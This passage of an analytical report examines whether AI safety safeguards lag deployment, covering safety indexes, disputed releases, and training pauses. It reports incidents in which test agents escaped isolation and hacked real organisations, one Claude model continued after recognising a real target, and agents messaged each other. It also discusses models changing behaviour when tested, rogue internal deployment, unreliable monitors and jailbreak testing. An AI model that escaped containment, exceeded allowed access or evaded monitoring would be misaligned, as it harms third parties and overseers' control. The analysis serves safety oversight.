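One objection to the index is that it rewards companies for publishing things. Removing the information-sharing domain changes the order only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but reviewers also relied on public documents in the other five domains. The institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor safety from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Scores would therefore be too low for a company that has good safeguards but doesn't disclose them, and too high for one that overstates its safeguards.

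Reviewers could also choose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret. Small differences in score, such as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are therefore meaningless. Large differences are more reliable. Mistral received an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth, while Anthropic's worst grade was a D+, so Anthropic would score higher under any weighting of the domains.

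Mistral objects that the method penalises developers of open-weight models. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its customers decide how to use a model and can build in the controls they need. It also said that open models are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The objection has some merit, since developers earn credit on one indicator for preventing customers from removing safeguards, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model.

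But this difficulty also leaves the public less protected, and it doesn't explain most of Mistral's score. An open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous abilities before release and answer a survey, but Mistral had no framework and didn't answer the survey. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which also release open-weight models, scored more than twice as high.

Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators reflect the institute's own priorities by giving companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. But strict reviewers could lower every company's grade without producing such wide gaps between companies.

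The findings behind the grades are more useful than the grades for judging whether safeguards lag deployment. None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on its flagship model. These controlled experiments measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. This gap in testing matters because a model can do well on a written exam about pathogens without being much help in a laboratory.

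OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use", so this safeguard lagged internal deployment. No other company revealed how its external tests related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse.

### Disclosure at release

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what developers disclose. Its average score reportedly fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The average can fall because companies disclose less, because the index's criteria become stricter, or because it adds secretive companies. Without separating these causes, the 18-point drop cannot be read as an equal decline in disclosure. Even a real decline in disclosure would not show that safeguards had weakened, since a company can stop describing a safeguard and keep using it.

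Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its safety document, or system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. When a card is late, customers and researchers use the model without the safety information. The company may still have finished its tests on time, but outsiders can't check this if it never publishes a card.

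Testing time is harder to judge. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's framework from that year relies on automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews. Automation can do in hours what once took people weeks, but it is better at repeating known tests than at finding a danger nobody has thought of. Shorter testing would not be a lag in safeguards if the reviews caught as many problems as before, but no published record shows whether they did.

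Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (August 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. A company can reorganise a team without reducing its work, so the number of people assigned to test each release would be better evidence than the team's name.

### Releases that may have broken the rules

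A company can break or weaken a promise without its safeguards lagging, for example by running a test but not publishing the result as promised. It can also keep a promise so vague that it requires almost nothing. Three disputed releases differ in how the promises related to safeguards.

xAI's is the clearest. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports xAI's explanation that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that an agent writing code may pose a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot does, since it acts on a computer as well as answering questions.

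If the limit covered every model, as the rule's wording suggests, people were using a model that xAI should have held back, because xAI released it before it met the limit. On xAI's reading, the safeguard lagged because the rule left out a risky use. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just within the limit. That model may be more honest than the earlier one, or xAI may have trained it with the test in mind. Outsiders could spot the problem only because xAI had set a numerical limit, which most of its competitors avoid doing.

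In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. Critics say this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursued aims of its own. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on a later page that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

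OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text was not ambiguous. The 2025 critique of the framework supports them, because ten months before the dispute it had identified cybersecurity as the one category that triggered this kind of safeguard.

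OpenAI may still have meant something different, and there is a reasonable case for that reading, because a model that can hack but can't carry out a long plan is less likely to escape control. But OpenAI couldn't reliably tell whether the model could carry out such a plan. If a safeguard depends on a test that doesn't exist, the company may never have to apply it. A more cautious rule would require the safeguard until someone shows that the model doesn't need it.

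Critics say OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without a required safeguard, which would be a lag in coverage. OpenAI says it kept its promise, in which case the promise was too weak to require that safeguard. No independent body existed to settle the dispute before release. Neither account shows that the omission harmed anyone.

The evidence against Google is weaker. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so its existing evaluations applied. The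 spokesperson later added that Google had run additional safety tests and found the model safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, in which case the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The jump in score doesn't prove this, because the same model can also score higher when given more time to think. If Google ran the additional tests before launch, it did not release an untested model, but it failed to publish the results.

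Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework would make a similar complaint harder to sustain. An update now needs a full reassessment only if it brings a material improvement and the company believes the improvement could undermine its earlier case for safety. The second condition spares the company from repeating every test after a minor change, but it also makes the decision depend on what the company believes about a risk it hasn't yet fully tested.

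### OpenAI's rewrite of its framework

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be the first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

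The break-in exposed a basic design weakness in safety frameworks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had left the model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do. A framework that adds protection only after a test detects danger fails when the test result or the company's own estimate is too low.

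OpenAI responded by extending one safeguard, which it now requires for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. New software checks the model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20% to the computing needed, so a training run that would have cost $100 million now costs about $120 million. A company under pressure to save money has an obvious reason to skip such a safeguard if it is optional.

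The monitoring has also covered every use of Astra with outside tools since 7 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Staff may have used the model earlier without this safeguard.

On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The paper described full safety cases as a long-term aim because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a reactor. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make the documentation mandatory. This requirement would move the first check from release to training, early enough to protect the company's own network and anyone its agents can reach from inside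 it.

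## Safeguards that failed in use

In the ten weeks before OpenAI proposed safety documentation for training runs, four developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations' systems during tests. These are the best-documented safeguard failures, although most of the accounts come from the organisations that made the mistakes. Misuse by customers and harm to people who confide in chatbots are harder to trace because much of the evidence is in private conversations.

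### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. It had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that it never planned to release. The agents were supposed to work in a closed environment, but some got onto the internet and searched Hugging Face for the answers to their test.

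According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and disclosed it publicly.

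The filters that stop customers from hacking were switched off for the test, so OpenAI was relying on isolation and monitoring. Isolation failed because the agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. A developer can't patch a flaw that nobody knows about, but it can put a second barrier behind the first.

The monitoring software raised alarms before the intrusion, but staff underestimated them. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alarm on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents got out through a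 different weakness the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Security staff at a large company deal with many false alarms, and real ones are easier to recognize in hindsight. But the staff had confirmed a serious compromise by 5 July, and the tests restarted two days later.

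After the intrusion, OpenAI withdrew the test, locked away the prototype and cut its research systems' access to the internet. It also promised overlapping, independent controls, automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and a central incident team. OpenAI wrote that its first new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which implies that the looser controls had made research faster. The repairs did not prevent another escape, which OpenAI disclosed in late September, according to Gioino.

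### One contractor's mistake at several developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest of the six runs dated from April.

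In one case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. It also broke into a third organisation's application. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public models were off. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and said it would monitor tests continuously and check its contractors more rigorously.

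Google's case had the same cause. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' protected systems in May during a test run by Irregular. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that turned out to belong to a real company, and the model could reach the internet when it should not have been able to. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Irregular says it told the developers in late July, so Google probably knew for about seven weeks before it told the public. Irregular had repaired its test environments by September, so the delay did not leave the same flaw in place.

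The harm seems to have been slight. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google said it did not consider the behaviour misalignment, and that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Anthropic similarly describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model.

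That description fits some of the runs better than others. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three Claude models, correctly identified the system it had reached as real in all four of its runs, but kept going. A newer research model stopped when it identified its target as real. As Anthropic says, three cases can't establish a trend, but they show that a model's training can act as a last safeguard when the others are off, and that this safeguard failed in Opus 4.7.

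CyberScoop reports that Irregular attributes the mistaken company name to "human oversight". A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had also not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. If so, the cause was partly an unclear division of responsibility, which a company can fix with a written agreement and a network check before each test.

OpenAI and Meta also had incidents in Irregular's tests. Sharing an evaluator spreads expertise between rivals, but one contractor's mistake can then put several developers' models on the open internet. Concentration among evaluators therefore adds a risk that doesn't show up in a count of developers.

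### A similar failure at a public institute

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names the other model involved as Claude Mythos 5.

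UK AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters, choices it describes as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". It had also told the agents which systems were off limits, so the models' failure to follow instructions matters more here than in Irregular's tests. The institute worked with GitHub, the software platform where some of the activity took place, to remove what the agents had left behind.

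AISI began the test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI explained the Hugging Face intrusion and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests. AISI doesn't sell models or have competitors, but it ran the test with the filters off and with live internet access.

### Misuse by customers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

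Claude's training to refuse such requests failed in this case. Anthropic's monitoring detected the attacks only after they had begun. The company spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts, warned the victims and the authorities, and then improved its detection software. Claude's errors also limited the damage, since some of the credentials it reported obtaining didn't work.

Restricting access to selected customers can fail too. In April 2026, a small group on a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They reportedly kept using it, though not for hacking. Restricted releases depend on ordinary account security, because a single leaked login can give outsiders a model that its developer considers too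 dangerous to release widely.

Other misuse is harder to blame on a particular developer. In September 2026, Google's security researchers described an attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026). Such an attack is a safeguard failure only if the attacker's model had safeguards, and someone with similar aims could download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

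### Whether companies protect their own use of AI

Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said at a briefing on 29 September that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought that running models with hacking safeguards off and doing too little adversarial testing might have contributed to the summer's incidents, but he did not point to a specific case.

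The day before the briefing, Chan and another speaker, Sam Manning, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with 20 co-authors (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper makes a more limited claim about internal use, arguing that companies use their strongest systems internally first and that existing reporting rules either cover this use poorly or don't specify what to report, so governments can't tell how well companies oversee it. The co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so the paper's call for mandatory reporting has support from senior people at two of the companies it would affect.

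At the briefing, Chan relied mainly on incidents that companies had already disclosed. These incidents show that developers switched safeguards off for hacking tests, but they provide much less evidence about the AI agents that write a company's code every day.

Developers say the tests had to run without filters that block hacking, because those filters would also prevent testers from measuring how well a model can hack. OpenAI and Anthropic add that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. OpenAI later checked this and found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems in this kind of test can fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

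If that is right, OpenAI already had tools that could have raised the alarm, and it could have let the reviewer monitor the test without blocking anything. Even with the 100-fold reduction, many attacks could remain across a large number of runs. If an agent would otherwise attack its surroundings in one run in a hundred, the reduction would bring that to one in 10,000, or about a hundred attacks in a million runs.

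For everyday internal use, the evidence points more to limited human oversight than to missing safeguards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, collects figures that the companies have published. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of these, which is one in 2,000 flagged records and at most one in a million overall.

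A low rate of human review isn't a failure in itself, since banks also use computers to check most card payments. The important measure is how often the automated monitor misses something serious, which nobody outside the companies can calculate from the number of flags. Chan told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

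Pistillo and colleagues expect human review to shrink further because it slows research and companies are competing on speed. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing that wait could make the sessions up to five times as fast, which would tempt any company that believes its rivals are about to remove it.

Outsiders had warned about internal use before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without people's knowledge. In its summer index, published in July, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

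### Wrongful-death suits

In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its product to make children emotionally dependent and had released it without adequate protection for them. Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day of the suit and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. In November 2025, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no court will rule on the mother's claims.

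The parents of a 16-year-old boy who died in April 2025 sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model he used, into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths.

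On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long conversations. This lag in the strength of safeguards affects the people who rely most on a chatbot. OpenAI added parental controls on 29 September 2025, about five weeks after the suit and almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

The parental controls are a clear example of a safeguard that came after deployment. OpenAI already allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT, and other software had offered such controls for many years. Engineers may have started work on them before the suit, but the fact that OpenAI released them so soon afterwards suggests that technical difficulty was not the main obstacle. Earlier controls might not have prevented any particular death, because a parent has to know about them and turn them on, and a teenager can open a different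 account.

Keeping a model's behaviour safe over hundreds of messages is a harder technical problem. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the model should fail much less often in ordinary use. Even a low failure rate matters, though, because OpenAI estimated that 1,500 in every million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

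### What incident counts can measure

Wider use and more reporting could together explain the whole 55% rise in incidents that Stanford's AI Index recorded between 2024 and 2025. If use grew by 30% and the chance that someone reports a harm grew by 20%, the count would rise by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56) without AI becoming more dangerous per use.

The 2026 test failures show how reporting can change the number of known incidents. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI identify its agents' role, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Google's disclosure came after a newspaper report. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, the Claude incidents from April might still be unknown. Part of any rise in the 2026 figures will therefore come from companies searching more thoroughly.

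The number of incidents also depends on how an incident is defined. The AI Incident Database, which supplies the AI Index with its figures, has separate entries for a Claude research model and a Meta model that got out of Irregular's tests. Irregular's mistakes could count as one incident, as four if each developer counts once, or as at least seven if each intrusion at Anthropic, Google and Meta counts. MIT researchers now use language models to sort the database's entries by cause and severity because there are so many, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

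A failure rate would be more useful than a count. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 give a rate of about one in 23,500, which applies only to runs that could have reached the internet. If the company repeated the same search each year, changes in the rate would show whether containment was improving.

### Whether safeguards are getting stronger

AISI has the best public trend data because its experts repeatedly attack different developers' safeguards. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. The experts took about ten minutes to find a general way past the older model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the newer model's, roughly a 40-fold increase.

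However, the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, and protection varied widely in strength by developer and type of misuse. Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user but not for a determined group. Developers have also given more attention to protection against biological misuse than to most other safeguards.

Oversight of agents may be moving in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues write that recent models have become harder to oversee, and Pistillo and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Developers can therefore get better at stopping customers from misusing a chatbot while falling behind in controlling their own agents. The 2026 record is consistent with safeguards for agents advancing more slowly than deployment, although nobody has yet measured this lag across model generations.

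### Haste, technical difficulty or error

The table classifies each case by the kind of lag and the explanation that fits it best.

| Case | Time from event to public disclosure | Kind of lag | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 13 days | Coverage (filters off); strength (isolation and response to alarms) | Technical difficulty for the escape; error, perhaps with haste, for the missed warnings |
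| Claude in Irregular's tests | About three months | Coverage (filters off); strength (isolation) | Error |
| Gemini in Irregular's test | About four months | Strength (isolation) | Error |
| AISI's tests | At most 10 days | Coverage (filters off, internet on) | A deliberate choice that misjudged the models |
| Espionage using Claude | About two months | Strength | Technical difficulty |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos | Within weeks | Strength | Probably error |
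| Teenagers using ChatGPT | Not comparable | Order (parental controls); strength (long conversations) | Low priority for the controls; technical difficulty for long conversations |

AISI has nothing to sell but did not avoid these failures, which counts against commercial haste as a complete explanation. But this is only one comparison, and the institute was following a practice it shared with the companies whose models it tests.

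Error and haste are also hard to separate, because people who are short of time check less. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, although the earliest had gone unnoticed since April. The check was quick enough to have been routine, and its absence suggests that Anthropic gave the safety of its tests a low priority, whether because of competition or because nobody expected a test to reach real companies.

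Haste most plausibly explains a failure when the developer had a warning and a practical remedy, as OpenAI did when its hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Waiting another week would have delayed research without keeping any product from customers. The *Raine* complaint alleges commercial haste most directly, and the court could check that allegation against OpenAI's schedule for testing GPT-4o and the messages in which managers set the launch date.

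## Releases and training held back for safety

Developers have also held models back until a safeguard was ready, which is evidence against the claim that safeguards generally lag deployment. This evidence is weaker if the developer gave up little by waiting, or would have waited anyway because it was short of chips or wanted publicity. Outsiders can rarely verify a company's motive, even though they can test whether a model is dangerous.

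OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It published a small version and withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to write fake news and spam. It then released bigger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost little by waiting because it had no product to sell at the time. The delay gave only about six months of protection, because two researchers from Brown University released their own copy in August. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt but couldn't check without access to the largest model.

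In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had, including filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI later faced a similar doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex and released it without the disputed safeguard. No public evidence shows that the protections delayed Opus 4, so its release is better seen as an example of a company having safeguards ready at launch than of one holding a model back.

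### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to attack. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread to other developers soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

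Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. Amazon also offered the model to approved customers through its cloud, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and pledged another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, according to Particle.news. It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

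AI companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful, so outside evidence of their capabilities matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a flaw the model already knows about into a working attack.

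It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at discovering flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Project Glasswing had paid for far more searching. The organisations could have produced the whole April rise with an older model if they had searched 2.4 times as much and found flaws at the same rate. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws matter.

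Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview fully took over one simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while no other model succeeded. But Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

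In April, most outsiders had no way to check any of this. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that people couldn't evaluate the model themselves and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The later tests largely dispel that suspicion for exploit development, but not for the discovery of new flaws.

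### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in those nine weeks the company went from considering no existing safeguard sufficient to selling a model of that class widely.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When one flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The classifiers cover three subjects:

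- Hacking, including the steps of an attack that come before and after the exploit.
- Biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough, so the new filter catches most requests in these fields.
- Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers.

Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

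Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the filters across many kinds of harmful request, and found none. In another test, the model complied with none of an outside partner's single-message hacking requests, even when the partner used one of 30 known jailbreaks. AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short session. The safeguards were therefore in place on release day, but the US government suspended the model three days later over a narrower bypass.

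The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they blocked some harmless work. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A precise filter takes longer to build than a crude one, so a company in a hurry can choose between weak protection and protection that annoys its customers. Anthropic chose the second, and as a result people such as biologists got a weaker model for most of their questions.

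### What the nine weeks cost

If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, which is a guess, nine weeks of waiting cost the company about $800 million at the second quarter's rate of sales. It still made an operating profit that quarter. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on the market by early June, but that model's hacking ability was about four months closer to the trend than Mythos Preview's, so Anthropic could wait nine weeks without giving up its lead. This fits the theory that safeguards lag deployment because companies are racing, though one case can't confirm it.

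Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power for a wide release. Mythos Preview cost customers more than twice as much per token as Fable 5. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. A chip shortage would explain limiting the number of users, but not why Anthropic chose security teams as the first users or built new hacking filters before the general release. Safety and capacity probably both played a part, and only Anthropic's internal capacity forecasts from the spring could show how much each mattered.

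The restriction also covered less than it seemed to. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for at least six weeks before the announcement, and a group of outsiders gained access to it on the first day.

### Training pauses in the summer

Holding back a release does not prevent an agent from escaping during training or testing. In the summer of 2026, developers also began to pause training and testing, mostly after something had gone wrong.

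OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a small case. The company had let some staff use a model trained for very long tasks, and the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, then restored access for limited use.

The break-in at Hugging Face led to a much larger slowdown, which OpenAI confirmed on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no restart date, while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Many other jobs involving its upcoming Astra model also had to wait until they met new security rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and *OpenAI says it paused AI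 training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) covered the announcement the same day. Some of the slowdown had begun by 30 July, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training.

Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It did so partly because of what Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's hacking test. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

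OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Some of this was unavoidable, because OpenAI's agents had just broken out of its network and it had to repair the network before it could safely run more of them. The pause did no obvious lasting damage to OpenAI's position, and its GPT-6 Astra was still among the highest-scoring models in October. Anthropic's own pause put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage, since neither company could use the other's whole pause to catch up or pull ahead. That also fits the racing explanation.

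Both companies also had a publicity motive. Nolan notes that they were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Hugging Face had independently confirmed the break-in that OpenAI gave as its reason for pausing, but outsiders had to take the companies' word for how long the pauses lasted. Although METR agreed to review both companies' incidents, reviewing what an agent did doesn't confirm when a training run stopped and restarted. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

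In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again after an internal model got around its security and onto the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, this time without a preceding incident. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text by processing a huge collection of writing. Amodei said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

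*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety work. If 100 people spend six weeks on safeguards, they do about twelve person-years of work. This is a real sacrifice, because the same people would otherwise have improved the models that Anthropic sells.

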